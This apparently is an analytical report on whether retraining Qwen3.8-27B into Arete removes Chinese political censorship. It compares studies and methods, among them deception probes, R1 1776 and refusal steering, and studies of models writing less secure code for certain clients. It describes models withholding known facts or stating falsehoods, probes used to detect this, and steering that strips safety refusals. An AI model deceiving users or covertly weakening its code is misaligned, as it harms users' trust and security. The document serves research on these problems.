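| Starting the answer | Writing the first words of the model's answer, usually a rephrasing of the question | Fewer refusals and more facts, but more false claims from the smaller model |
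| Writing as the user | Starting a user's message and having the model continue it | Worse than asking normally |

The largest improvement was in the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts, and the version fine-tuned for honesty revealed 73%. The fine-tuning examples didn't mention the censored subjects, so they couldn't have taught the model any of those facts. The model also wasn't copying a Western teacher, and the researchers generally got better results when a censored model wrote the training answers than when a Western one did. Nous's experiment has neither control.

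Adding 16 unrelated examples to the prompt brings out facts that the model otherwise withholds. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so those facts must already have been available to the model. The content of the examples hardly seems to matter, since random chat exchanges also made the answers notably more honest. This suggests that the suppression works best at the start of a conversation and weakens as other text fills the prompt. These findings fit Nous's description of the behaviour as "applied thin" better than any of Nous's own results do.

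Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, so some of Arete's improvement might have come from further training on any subject. But the source of the answers seems to matter too, since training on a DeepSeek model's answers to the same questions lowered the honesty scores. Answers from a Chinese model can therefore make another model less honest even when the questions aren't about politics.

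The two most effective prompting methods also considerably raised the honesty scores of larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-R1, which scored below 30 out of 100 when asked normally. The study didn't include Qwen3.8-27B, but that model likely also has the knowledge that earlier Qwen models had and suppressed.

Two features of the study limit what it implies about Arete. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones they always refused. This suits a study of falsehoods, but it favours subjects on which the models are known to have some of the facts. The answer key also contains only facts that GPT-4.1-mini readily produces, so they are fairly famous. Most of Nous's prompts are requests for a documented fact, often about a particular regulation. Qwen3.8-27B therefore very likely knows what happened in Tiananmen Square, but the study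 provides little evidence about whether it knows the rules on private tutoring.

None of the methods eliminated false answers. The best ones might have come closer if the suppression only blocked access to facts the models had stored, but many of the remaining false answers are probably ordinary mistakes.

### Can the model recognise its own false answers?

A model that has the correct information but withholds it may also be able to recognise its answer as false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. The censored models judged accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such censorship. Asking the models directly to admit to false answers worked less well. The larger model did so after false answers but also after some truthful ones, and the smaller model did so more often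 after truthful answers than after false ones.

The researchers also tried probes, small classifiers that estimate whether a statement is deceptive from a model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text). The training examples were about other subjects. In one pair, the model states that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to lie. On the censored answers, the probe did almost as well as asking the smaller model to grade itself, though it did worse on the larger one. The activations therefore seem to contain some sign that an official answer is false.

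Another experiment found no such trace. *Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs* applied a deception probe to Qwen2.5-72B, an earlier Alibaba model, with 50 politically sensitive questions and 50 harmless ones. It measured how often the probe scored a sensitive question above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probe got 0.454, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few questions. A similar probe on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, got 0.714.

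This could mean that Qwen2.5 stores the official line as ordinary fact. That would weaken Nous's account, because the bias would look more like something the model had learned from its pretraining text. But Meta had no reason to train Llama to lie about China, so the Llama probe was probably reacting to the subject of the questions rather than to deception, and the Qwen2.5 probe may have done the same. The experiment also compared types of question, whereas Casademunt and colleagues compared false answers with truthful ones, so it is not a failed replication of their work.

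### When the official line entered the model

The most direct test of the timing claim is to look at a model before post-training. NewsAnarchist reported that Qwen 3.5 gave accurate answers about Tiananmen Square at that stage, citing an interpretability study (a study of a model's internal calculations). According to the same digest, a small set of internal directions determined how the model responded after post-training. A direction is a pattern across the thousands of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next, and researchers can strengthen or remove it to see how the answer changes.

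If the digest is right, this supports Nous's view of both when the behaviour was added and how shallow it is. But the digest is a second-hand account of an earlier model, and developers perhaps have more reason to add a specific evasion about Tiananmen Square than about any other subject. Before post-training, a model could discuss 1989 openly and still describe Chinese economic policy in the government's terms.

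The main evidence against the bias arising only late in training comes from Waight and colleagues. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution.

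Alibaba developed the app Xuexi Qiangguo, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department. That doesn't show that it trained Qwen on the app's articles, but state media text could have reached Qwen without them, because other sites copy it. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't keep state media out of a model just by blocking a list of official newspapers.

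Text of this kind can influence a model's answers even after post-training. In the Llama experiment, the researchers trained each model on the extra articles and then gave it standard post-training in English, and the pro-government slant remained. State-scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, which suggests that the wording of the scripts had an effect beyond that of the events they described. A random sample of other Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, but the model trained on it still described China as autocratic.

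Human graders also found the milder slant of American models in Chinese. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each question was asked in, judged GPT-3.5's answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, GPT and Claude models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language if the country had less press freedom. The developers of these models had no reason to add this slant in post-training.

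But pretraining on web text doesn't explain Qwen's results in English. Western developers also train on huge amounts of web text, yet their models had propaganda rates below 1% on Nous's test, compared with 22% for Qwen. Preferring one answer in a pair is also much milder than replacing the facts with the official line. Alibaba may have used more Chinese text than its Western competitors, which could account for some of the difference, but a gap that large probably has a deliberate cause as well.

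The answer may depend on the type of behaviour. Refusals and stock deflections almost certainly come from post-training, because pretraining text such as newspapers contains few examples of an AI assistant explaining its main function. Official framing, the more common problem in current Chinese models, could come from pretraining or post-training, and "applied late" is wrong for whatever part comes from pretraining.

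An observation about a DeepSeek model weakly supports this mixed account. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model, but left it out because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 did. They suggest this may be because the original Llama was uncensored. If so, the pretrained model matters as well as the examples it is later trained on. But DeepSeek's examples may also have contained little about politics.

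If some of the official line comes from Chinese pretraining text, it is most likely to survive in Arete's Chinese answers. In the Llama experiment, training on Chinese articles had the largest effects in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. Nous's English examples may likewise have changed Arete's Chinese answers less than its English ones.

### Whether the old answers come back

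Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards China and endorse official positions less often than the originals, but that the original lean "can still creep out". This is direct evidence against the claim that the change is permanent in those models. Nous may have trained Arete more thoroughly, but the other developers also started with Qwen models and presumably also expected the bias to stay away.

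The retrained model could still show state-aligned behaviour for two reasons. The retraining may have missed some subjects or ways of asking, leaving the old behaviour unchanged there. Or it may have taught the model a new response without erasing the old one, which then reappears when a prompt is unusual. More training examples would fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix because nobody can list every unusual prompt in advance.

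A developer can easily miss some subjects. According to China Media Project, Can Rager and David Bau got DeepSeek-R1 to list the sensitive topics it had been trained to avoid, and the list was completely different when they asked in Chinese. A developer who wrote training examples from the English list would miss much of the Chinese one. Casademunt and colleagues cite other work by Rager and colleagues, which found that refusals in line with the Party's positions persisted even in supposedly "decensored" models.

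People have underestimated this problem before. In *9th June 2024*, Willison (2024) relayed the impression that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2 were already free of the censorship. That supports Nous's view that removal is easy, but a few prompts aren't enough to tell whether a model has lost a behaviour or just shows it less often.

Some of the 216 answers on which Arete still scores 0 for facts may also reflect leftover suppression. A method from the honesty study would test this better than repeating the questions would. It involves putting 16 unrelated answers in the prompt before each question. If Arete then stated many of the missing facts, its weights would still hold knowledge that it normally leaves out.

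Further fine-tuning by users is another risk. Many companies that adopt an open-weight model train it again for their own purposes. Everyday chat data was enough to loosen Alibaba's censorship in the Qwen3 models, so it could also loosen Nous's correction. If the bias came entirely from post-training, undoing the effects of both Alibaba's and Nous's post-training should leave a model that answers about as frankly as it did after pretraining. If the model also learned the official line in pretraining, that line could return. In either case, further training on a Chinese model's answers might bring it back.

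### Tests that would separate the claims

Researchers could run most of the necessary tests with the weights and data that Nous has released.

| Test | Result that would support Nous | Result that would count against Nous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before post-training | Accurate answers in English and Chinese | Official framing already present |
| Arete with Chinese prompts | Propaganda rate close to the English one | Much more propaganda than in English |
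| Arete in long conversations | No change after dozens of exchanges | The official line returns as the conversation goes on |
| Further fine-tuning of Arete on unrelated subjects | Answers stay frank | Propaganda rate rises towards Qwen's |

The model can be tested before post-training only if Alibaba makes that version available. The test would also need different prompts, since a model at that stage only continues text. The plain text completions from the honesty study would work if used carefully. A document that contrasts a censored AI with an unbiased one steers the model towards a particular answer, so a more neutral opening, such as the start of an encyclopedia article, would test framing more fairly.

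Each of Nous's training examples pairs one prompt with one answer, so long conversations are worth testing. If Alibaba's censorship weakens as a conversation fills up with other text, Nous's correction might weaken too. Users who work with an agent for hours would notice first.

The most useful addition would be a control run that trains Qwen3.8-27B with Nous's settings on Inkling's answers to about 29,000 questions on cooking, physics and software, then tests it on the 803 prompts. If the propaganda rate fell to 2% or 3%, the political examples would have been almost unnecessary, and the case for a thin layer would be very strong. If it stayed near 22%, Arete's improvement would have come from what Inkling's answers said about China. Nous could also repeat its own run with 300 and 3,000 examples, since a thin layer should mostly disappear after the first few hundred. At present nobody knows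 whether the other 28,000 made any difference.

Probes could help show whether the change is permanent, but only if researchers use them carefully. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, so a difference between Qwen's and Arete's activations would prove little. A probe that found nothing would also prove little, as the Qwen2.5 result shows. A better test would be to find the directions that carry the evasion in Qwen3.8-27B, assuming it works like Qwen 3.5, and strengthen them in Arete. If Arete then repeated the official line, the old mechanism would still be there, and Nous's training would only have stopped ordinary English questions from triggering it.

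## Other methods of removing political censorship from Chinese models

At least one other company retrained a Chinese model to remove political censorship before Nous did. Other developers have instead edited a model's weights or altered its internal calculations while it writes an answer. Most of them report large improvements, but they tested different models, asked different questions and defined failure differently.

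### R1 1776

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The method resembles the one Nous later used. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise prompts on those topics in several languages. It collected 40,000 prompts this way, discarded any that contained personal information, and prepared factual answers that included the step-by-step reasoning R1 normally writes. The need to remove personal information suggests that real users wrote at least some of the prompts, whereas a language model probably wrote most of Nous's.

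Perplexity tested both models on 1,000 prompts. The original censored about 85% of the sensitive ones, and R1 1776 censored none. Scores on four public benchmarks barely changed. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, where the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, or about a third of one problem. In a typical example from eWeek, the models were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 discussed financial risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

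China Media Project was much less impressed with R1 1776. It found more nuance in the model's English answers, but the Chinese answers had hardly changed. They still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China, praised the government's record in Xinjiang and accused foreign critics of making false claims.

This seems to contradict the score of 0%, because Perplexity had also tested in several languages. But Perplexity says on its *R1 1776* model page that it measured how likely a model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. A flat statement that Taiwan belongs to China isn't evasive, so some graders may not have flagged it. The test may also have contained few Chinese prompts. China Media Project reported too few answers to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can score 0% on its developer's test and still repeat the official line. This matters for Arete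 because Nous trained only in English, while Perplexity used a multilingual classifier to find its training prompts and still had this problem in Chinese.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 English prompts, chosen because the original R1 censored them and three American models didn't treat them as harmful. R1 1776 censored none of them, which supports Perplexity's result for English.

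For 600 of the prompts, the researchers compared the factual accuracy of R1 1776's answers with that of uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1 by changing the prompt. OpenAI's o3 judged the original's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. According to GPT-4.1, he was not a student leader and had only signed the manifesto.

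These percentages show which answer the judges preferred, not how often R1 1776 was wrong. The researchers were also comparing it with their own technique, so they had some interest in the outcome. Still, training on Inkling's answers might also have introduced errors in Arete like those about Qin, which were plausible details that made a dissident's life fit a familiar story. Nous's evaluation would often miss such errors.

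### ReAligned-Qwen3.5

The closest predecessor to Arete is ReAligned-Qwen3.5, a family of retrained Qwen models by Eric Hartford, chief scientist of Lazarus AI. Lazarus AI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 27B* (2026) dates the 27-billion-parameter version to 3 March 2026, eight months before Arete.

Lazarus AI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, the model page for a smaller version, explains the method. Hartford first trained a classifier on about 1.5 million examples to estimate whether an answer to a prompt reflects a pro-China bias. He then generated prompts on a wide range of censored topics, had Qwen3.5 answer them, and discarded every prompt it answered acceptably, so that the training targeted only the behaviour he wanted to change. A similar filter might have cut Nous's training set roughly in half, since 45% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers in Nous's evaluation scored 0 for facts.

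The training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on direct, factual answers, as with Arete. The second was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. The main criterion for a good score was that the classifier found no pro-China bias. The model also gained points for coherent writing and for refusing harmful requests unrelated to politics, and lost points for formulaic prose. Hartford trained only a small set of added weights, using LoRA, whereas Nous trained all of the language model's weights.

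On Lazarus AI's own benchmark, the rate of ideological bias fell from 84.2% to 4.1%. This is close to the 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 2.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by then. The page gives one set of scores for the whole family, although its members range from 0.8 billion to at least 27 billion parameters and probably didn't all do equally well.

It also doesn't name the grader. If the classifier that guided the training also graded the benchmark, the 4.1% result mainly shows that the model learned to score well with the classifier. Hartford reports that the classifier is 99.8% accurate, but it could be much less accurate on answers from a model trained against it. For this reason, he recommends additional human evaluation. Nous avoided the worst of this problem by not using reinforcement learning.

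Hartford is more open than most developers about what could go wrong. Hartford warns that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutional framing, that its behaviour may vary between languages, and that training can't reliably recover a fact the original model never learned, but the page has no measurements of these problems. Hartford also rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests. This is a sensible precaution, and Nous reports nothing similar, but the page has no safety scores to show whether it worked.

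### Other versions of Qwen3.8-27B

Interpretic AI published its modified Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026, six days before Nous released Arete. The two releases are the most useful pair to compare because both companies started from the same model.

| | Arete-27B | Interpretic's version |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | All of the language model's weights, through further training | An unspecified set of weights, through a "targeted weight edit" |
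| What outsiders can examine | Weights, training data and evaluation | Weights, but no paper or code |
| Test | 803 English prompts written for Nous's evaluation | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, from Pan and Xu |
| Judge | Grok 4.7 | Not named |
| What counts as a failure | Adopting the official line | A censored answer |
| Failures before | 22% | 86.7% |
| Failures after | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Each company removed about 96% of the failures it measured, but their tests differed, so the two models aren't necessarily equally good. Interpretic's test was harder in some ways, because it used Pan and Xu's more sensitive questions and asked them in Chinese. But it included only 113 sensitive questions, so the model's true failure rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Nous's test is larger and also grades answers for factual accuracy, whereas Interpretic's result doesn't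 show how many of the newly uncensored answers were correct. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, no third party had replicated Interpretic's result by 1 November.

Anyone can download both models and run each on the other's test. If Interpretic's edit added no new information, its fact score on Nous's 803 prompts would roughly measure what Qwen already knew. A score near Arete's 2.98 would suggest that Inkling's answers mostly brought out knowledge already in the weights. A score near Qwen's 2.32 would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have failed to bring that knowledge out.

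A hobbyist's attempt to retrain the same model had little success. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes using preference optimisation to train an adapter (a small set of added weights). The original Qwen3.8-27B passed 10 of 18 questions about China, and the retrained version passed 12. This was no better than attaching an adapter trained for the older Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, which also got 12 without any further training. Both versions failed questions about the Tiananmen crackdown and the "tank man" photograph in all three samples.

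The same training data had worked on all 18 questions with Qwen3.6. Eighteen questions are very few, but the difference between the two generations is too large to dismiss. Alibaba may have trained the evasion more firmly into Qwen3.8, or some technical difference may have made this recipe unsuitable for it. Either way, the result calls for caution in applying evidence from older Qwen models to Qwen3.8-27B, and it counts somewhat against Nous's description of the bias as thin. Nous did succeed on the same model, so the behaviour isn't especially hard to remove with enough examples and training of all the weights, though it may be harder to remove with less extensive training.

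### Compressing and steering

In November 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released DeepSeek R1 Slim, a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 from which it had also removed Chinese censorship. Futurism's *AI Uncensored* presents this as a workaround for DeepSeek-R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or comparisons between Xi Jinping and Winnie-the-Pooh. Multiverse Computing (2025) says the compressed model's core safety filters remain intact.

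Compressing R1 and removing its censorship at the same time makes the result harder to compare with the original. Compression usually loses some information, so if the smaller model left a fact out of an answer about Chinese politics, the cause could be either remaining censorship or the compression. Compressing R1 without changing its political behaviour would provide the missing control.

A month later, researchers at the same company published *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a method that changes a model's activations but not its weights. They gave Qwen models about 1,500 politically sensitive prompts and 3,700 ordinary ones on subjects such as mathematics and programming. They compared the activations on prompts that a model refused with those on prompts it answered, and found a direction associated with refusing. While the model writes an answer, a program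 shifts its activations away from refusal.

This steering method requires only prompts and a judge that can tell refusals from real answers, not new answers to train on. The operator can also turn the steering off, whereas undoing retraining requires a copy of the original model. However, the operator needs software that can intervene in the model's calculations.

The researchers measured political refusals on 340 sensitive prompts about China and safety on 100 harmful requests that any model should decline.

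| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen, no reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

Some of the 340 prompts ask for help with things like inciting an insurrection, and the researchers considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable rather than aiming for zero. Naseh and colleagues found that o3-mini-high, an American model, declined about 83% of the prompts in what seems to be the same collection. The remaining 24% is therefore not necessarily a worse result than Arete's 0.9%, and the steered model may now answer some requests that it should still refuse.

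After steering, the largest model refused harmful requests as reliably as before, but the smallest non-reasoning model complied with nearly half of them. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent political and safety refusals in much the same way, so weakening one weakens the other, while large models represent them differently. When the comparison prompts were all about China, however, even the 80-billion-parameter model refused only 81% to 91% of the harmful requests, depending on how the steering direction was calculated.

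Qwen3.8-27B lies between these sizes, and nobody knows how much it separates the two kinds of refusal. Arete was fine-tuned, which is a different method, so it may not have the same problem, but the result is another reason to test Arete's safety refusals.

Steering the 80-billion-parameter model also lowered its score on difficult engineering questions from 77% to 68%, although its scores in elementary mathematics, programming and following instructions changed little. Multiverse Computing's page for the model it released for general use, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, describes benchmark performance as effectively unchanged. The released model may use different settings from the experiment, but a customer with engineering work would do well to test it on that work first.

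The researchers also used the method in reverse, steering the model towards refusal. This raised the share of questions about world politics that it declined from 25% to as much as 72%, with a modest increase in refusals of ordinary prompts. The political questions included ones about Britain's health service and the president of the European Commission. Steering more strongly made the model refuse almost everything.

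### Why removing refusals leaves the official line

Stopping a model from refusing doesn't determine what it says instead. Suppose a model replies "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that subject" when asked why the invented Harbour Post closed. If its training has made "the owners closed a failing business" the most probable explanation, the user will get that explanation once the refusal is removed. Lin argues that fine-tuning isn't a filter over a neutral core, so the model may have no neutral answer to give.

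Removing refusals can leave most of a model's censorship in place, as it would have with DeepSeek-R1. Naseh and colleagues sorted its censored answers into plain refusals and stock statements of the official position. Only 2.7% were refusals, so replacing every one with an honest answer would have fixed about 270 of the 10,030 prompts. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused just 13 of the same prompts, so removing its refusals would have changed almost none of its answers. The researchers didn't report how often its other answers followed the official line.

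Refusals and official framing can also be separate behaviors in the same model. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, an anonymous study, found that Qwen 3.5 tended to deflect questions about Tiananmen Square and Xi Jinping but answered questions about Taiwan, Xinjiang and Falun Gong with propaganda. A developer who tested only questions about Tiananmen could remove the deflection without noticing that the propaganda remained.

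Fixed refusals may also be easier to remove than the habit of repeating the official line. When Naseh and colleagues trained a model to censor, examples that all used the same refusal led it to censor its answers to 98.5% of the test prompts. The same number of examples with more varied censored answers led it to censor 82%. A fixed refusal uses the same few words on every subject, while the official line on Taiwan has little in common with the official line on press freedom. Removing a habit isn't simply the reverse of teaching it, but a change aimed at one recurring phrase would probably generalise more easily than one that had to correct many different accounts.

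Some answers mix appeals for balance with propaganda. In early 2025 China Media Project tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs had trained with the help of DeepSeek-R1. When asked about Taiwan, the model recommended an open mind and respect for different views, then insisted that the island was Chinese territory. This answer would pass a test that only checked for refusals, and a careless reader might think it balanced.

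*Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) also reports that removing Qwen's safety training brings out its existing political bias rather than making it neutral, though the outlet that published it is not a strong source. General-purpose tools for removing refusals also strip out safety behaviour, such as declining to help with violent crime.

The distinction is less clear in practice. DeepSeek-R1 skipped its usual reasoning before both refusals and official statements. García-Ferrero and colleagues' judge also counted deflections, omissions and answers that repeated the government's position as refusals, so the fall from 92% to 24% probably includes some improvement in framing. But the published rate combines all of these, and the researchers didn't measure whether the new answers were accurate. Their experiment therefore can't fully support Multiverse's promise of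 "balanced, objective answers" from its released model.

A developer who wants to change the framing deliberately needs either better answers for the model to imitate or a judge that can recognise the official line. Perplexity and Nous supplied answers, while Hartford used both answers and a judge. All three had to decide what a good account of a disputed subject looks like, which isn't necessary just to stop refusals. This decision makes the work more expensive and gives the developer more influence over what the model says about politics.

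### Published results

The rates below show how often each model failed its developer's own test. They are useful for comparing a model before and after a change, but not for ranking the methods, because the developers counted different things as failures. Hirundo reported that the failure rate of its modified Qwen3-Coder fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on the company's own questions.

| Method | Base model | Test | Before | After | Side effects and remaining problems |
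|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776: fine-tuning on new answers | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 prompts in several languages | About 85% | 0% | Official line persisted in some Chinese answers; signs of lower factual accuracy |
| ReAligned-Qwen3.5: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5 | Lazarus AI's benchmark of ideological bias | 84.2% | 4.1% | Developer warns of possible overcorrection towards Western framing |
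| Refusal Steering: changing activations while the model runs | Qwen3-Next-80B | 340 political prompts, some of them harmful | 92% | 24% | Lower engineering score; much weaker safety refusals in smaller models |
| BigBubba: preference optimisation of added weights | Qwen3.8-27B | 18 questions about China | 44% | 33% | Tiananmen questions still failed; no change on five safety and capability questions |
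| Interpretic's weight edit | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% | Accuracy of the new answers unknown |
| Arete-27B: fine-tuning on new answers | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 prompts in English | 22% | 0.9% | Agent scores almost unchanged; effects on Chinese answers and safety refusals unknown |

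## Whether political bias affects the code a model writes

Nous Research also gives a security reason for the retraining, citing studies in which Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt indicated an American client. It attributes this to the models' political outlook, though it accepts that nobody may have designed the behaviour, so it says that Arete addresses "a potential root cause". If Nous is right, the retraining matters even to a company whose programmers never ask the model about politics. For that to be true, naming an American client must make the code less secure, and the effect must come from the same training that makes the models repeat the official line in political answers.

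### DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive names

An early study of this kind is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model without the filters in DeepSeek's app. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which described a client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times, and a language model judged the security of all 30,250 answers. Compared with a human's ratings of 85 answers, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

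The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% when the prompt named no client to 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code. Given a more complex prompt about Uyghurs, R1 built a working web app whose admin panel anyone could open without logging in. A similar site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

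The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike ran fifty tasks five times each, giving only 250 answers per description, so a difference of eight points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, three or four differences of that size could occur even if the client had no effect. The results for whole topics are probably more reliable, since CrowdStrike combined the same place or group with several kinds of organisation. But the names it singles out are sensitive in China. Its list also included many American companies, and it doesn't report that naming them made the code worse, so the study supports a slightly different claim from the one Nous makes.

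Two researchers couldn't reproduce the effect, as gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They tested two of CrowdStrike's descriptions and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. They graded the code first on a scale of 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, which checks code with a scanner instead of a language model. None of these tests showed a noticeable difference.

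This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. An experiment with 100 answers per description would miss a rise from 19% to 27% about 70% of the time. The researchers also found that 85% of R1's code was vulnerable with no sensitive name in the prompt, which left little room for it to get worse. The two studies must have used very different tasks or standards, and the researchers say CrowdStrike left out many details they needed to repeat its work.

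### American clients

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, is closer to Nous's claim. It compared code models wrote for a US federal agency with code they wrote for no named client. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher for the agency. The increase was 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Kimi K2.5's score didn't change. The one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the agency, with a score 18% lower.

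This comparison changes both the country and the type of organisation. Qwen3-Coder might write a more elaborate program for any government agency, with more places to make a mistake. Booz Allen also had a prompt naming a Chinese central government agency, which would have been a better comparison, but the 130% figure isn't based on it. The models also refused so many tasks that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. If a model refused different tasks for different clients, the remaining programs weren't fully comparable.

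Outside experts disagreed about the report. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that Booz Allen had published too little evidence to support its causal claims, and that real government staff were unlikely to write such prompts. Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He suspected it was a side effect of training models to follow the Party's line rather than sabotage. He added that an agent could learn who its client is from a licence notice in the code it is editing, even if the user never names the client.

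### Hirundo's experiment

Hirundo ran a more controlled test, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). The company had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an Alibaba programming model, repeatedly build a web service that let users sign up, log in and store a private piece of text. Only the phrase describing the client changed between prompts. Neutral prompts either named no client or mentioned a local football fan club.

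Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked. A successful attack is more convincing than a language model's opinion because it demonstrates the flaw, and it can reveal problems that a scanner can miss. According to *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, a scanner flagged only 2 of 1,840 apps, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. The main flaw was that an app checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the requested text belonged to that user, so anyone with an account could read everyone else's texts.

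Hirundo reported three gaps. It then retrained the model to remove its political bias and repeated the test.

| Clients compared | Flaw counted | Apps per model | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Exploitable | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong pro-democracy group and neutral client | Leaks private text | 190 and 380 | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
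| US defence contractor and neutral client, with an instruction to write secure code | Exploitable | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

According to Hirundo's statistical tests, the gaps in the original model were all unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is much less certain. With 190 apps for each contractor, the 11-point gap could plausibly be between about 2 and 20 points. The three comparisons also use different pairs of clients and different flaws. If Hirundo chose them from a larger set after seeing the results, the true gaps are probably smaller than reported.

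Hirundo tested one model on one task. It chose that task because the gap there had been the clearest in a small trial of 11 tasks, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. Other tasks may well have smaller gaps or none. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, since it fixes models for organisations and has released the retrained version.

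Even the best results for the original model were poor. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that more than half of the Chinese contractor's apps failed too, so anyone planning to use this code would need other safeguards. Adding the missing ownership check to every app would fix that leak for all clients, whatever caused the difference between them.

### What the retraining changed

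Hirundo retrained the model using what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training that removes one behaviour while preserving the model's other abilities. According to Antipov, the retraining used no programming tasks and none of the client descriptions from the experiment. It cut the model's failure rate on Hirundo's political questions from 46.6% to 4.0%, and none of the three code gaps was statistically significant afterwards. This result is relevant to Arete because Nous also trained on political answers, not code.

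This is the best available evidence for Nous's theory, but a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. The gap between the American and Chinese contractors shrank by 10 points, and the margin of error on that change is about 14. With the security instruction, it shrank by 14 points, with a margin of about 19. Only the change for the Hong Kong group, 14 points with a margin of about 12, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

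The three reductions would be an unlikely coincidence if the retraining had done nothing. However, gaps chosen because they were large tend to shrink when measured again, even if the model stays the same. Rerunning the original model on new samples would show how much the gaps shrink without retraining.

The apps also became safer for clients with no connection to Chinese politics. Leaks in these neutral apps fell from 37% to 30%, and with the security instruction, the share that were exploitable fell from 59% to 48%. The retraining may therefore have changed how the model builds this kind of app in general. On ten other programming tasks, the share of exploitable apps stayed close to the original model's. A control run that retrains the model on unrelated material, like the one suggested earlier for Arete, would show whether the political content of the training mattered.

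One significant gap remained in Hirundo's other comparisons. The retrained model still wrote less secure code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo's explanation is that the model now responds to the type of organisation rather than the country, which fits the nearly equal results for the two contractors. But the type of organisation may also have mattered before the retraining. Although it can't explain the original gap between the two defence contractors, it could explain part of the other two gaps, where Hirundo compared a contractor or a campaign group with a football club or no client. A democracy group in another country would have been a better comparison for the one in Hong Kong.

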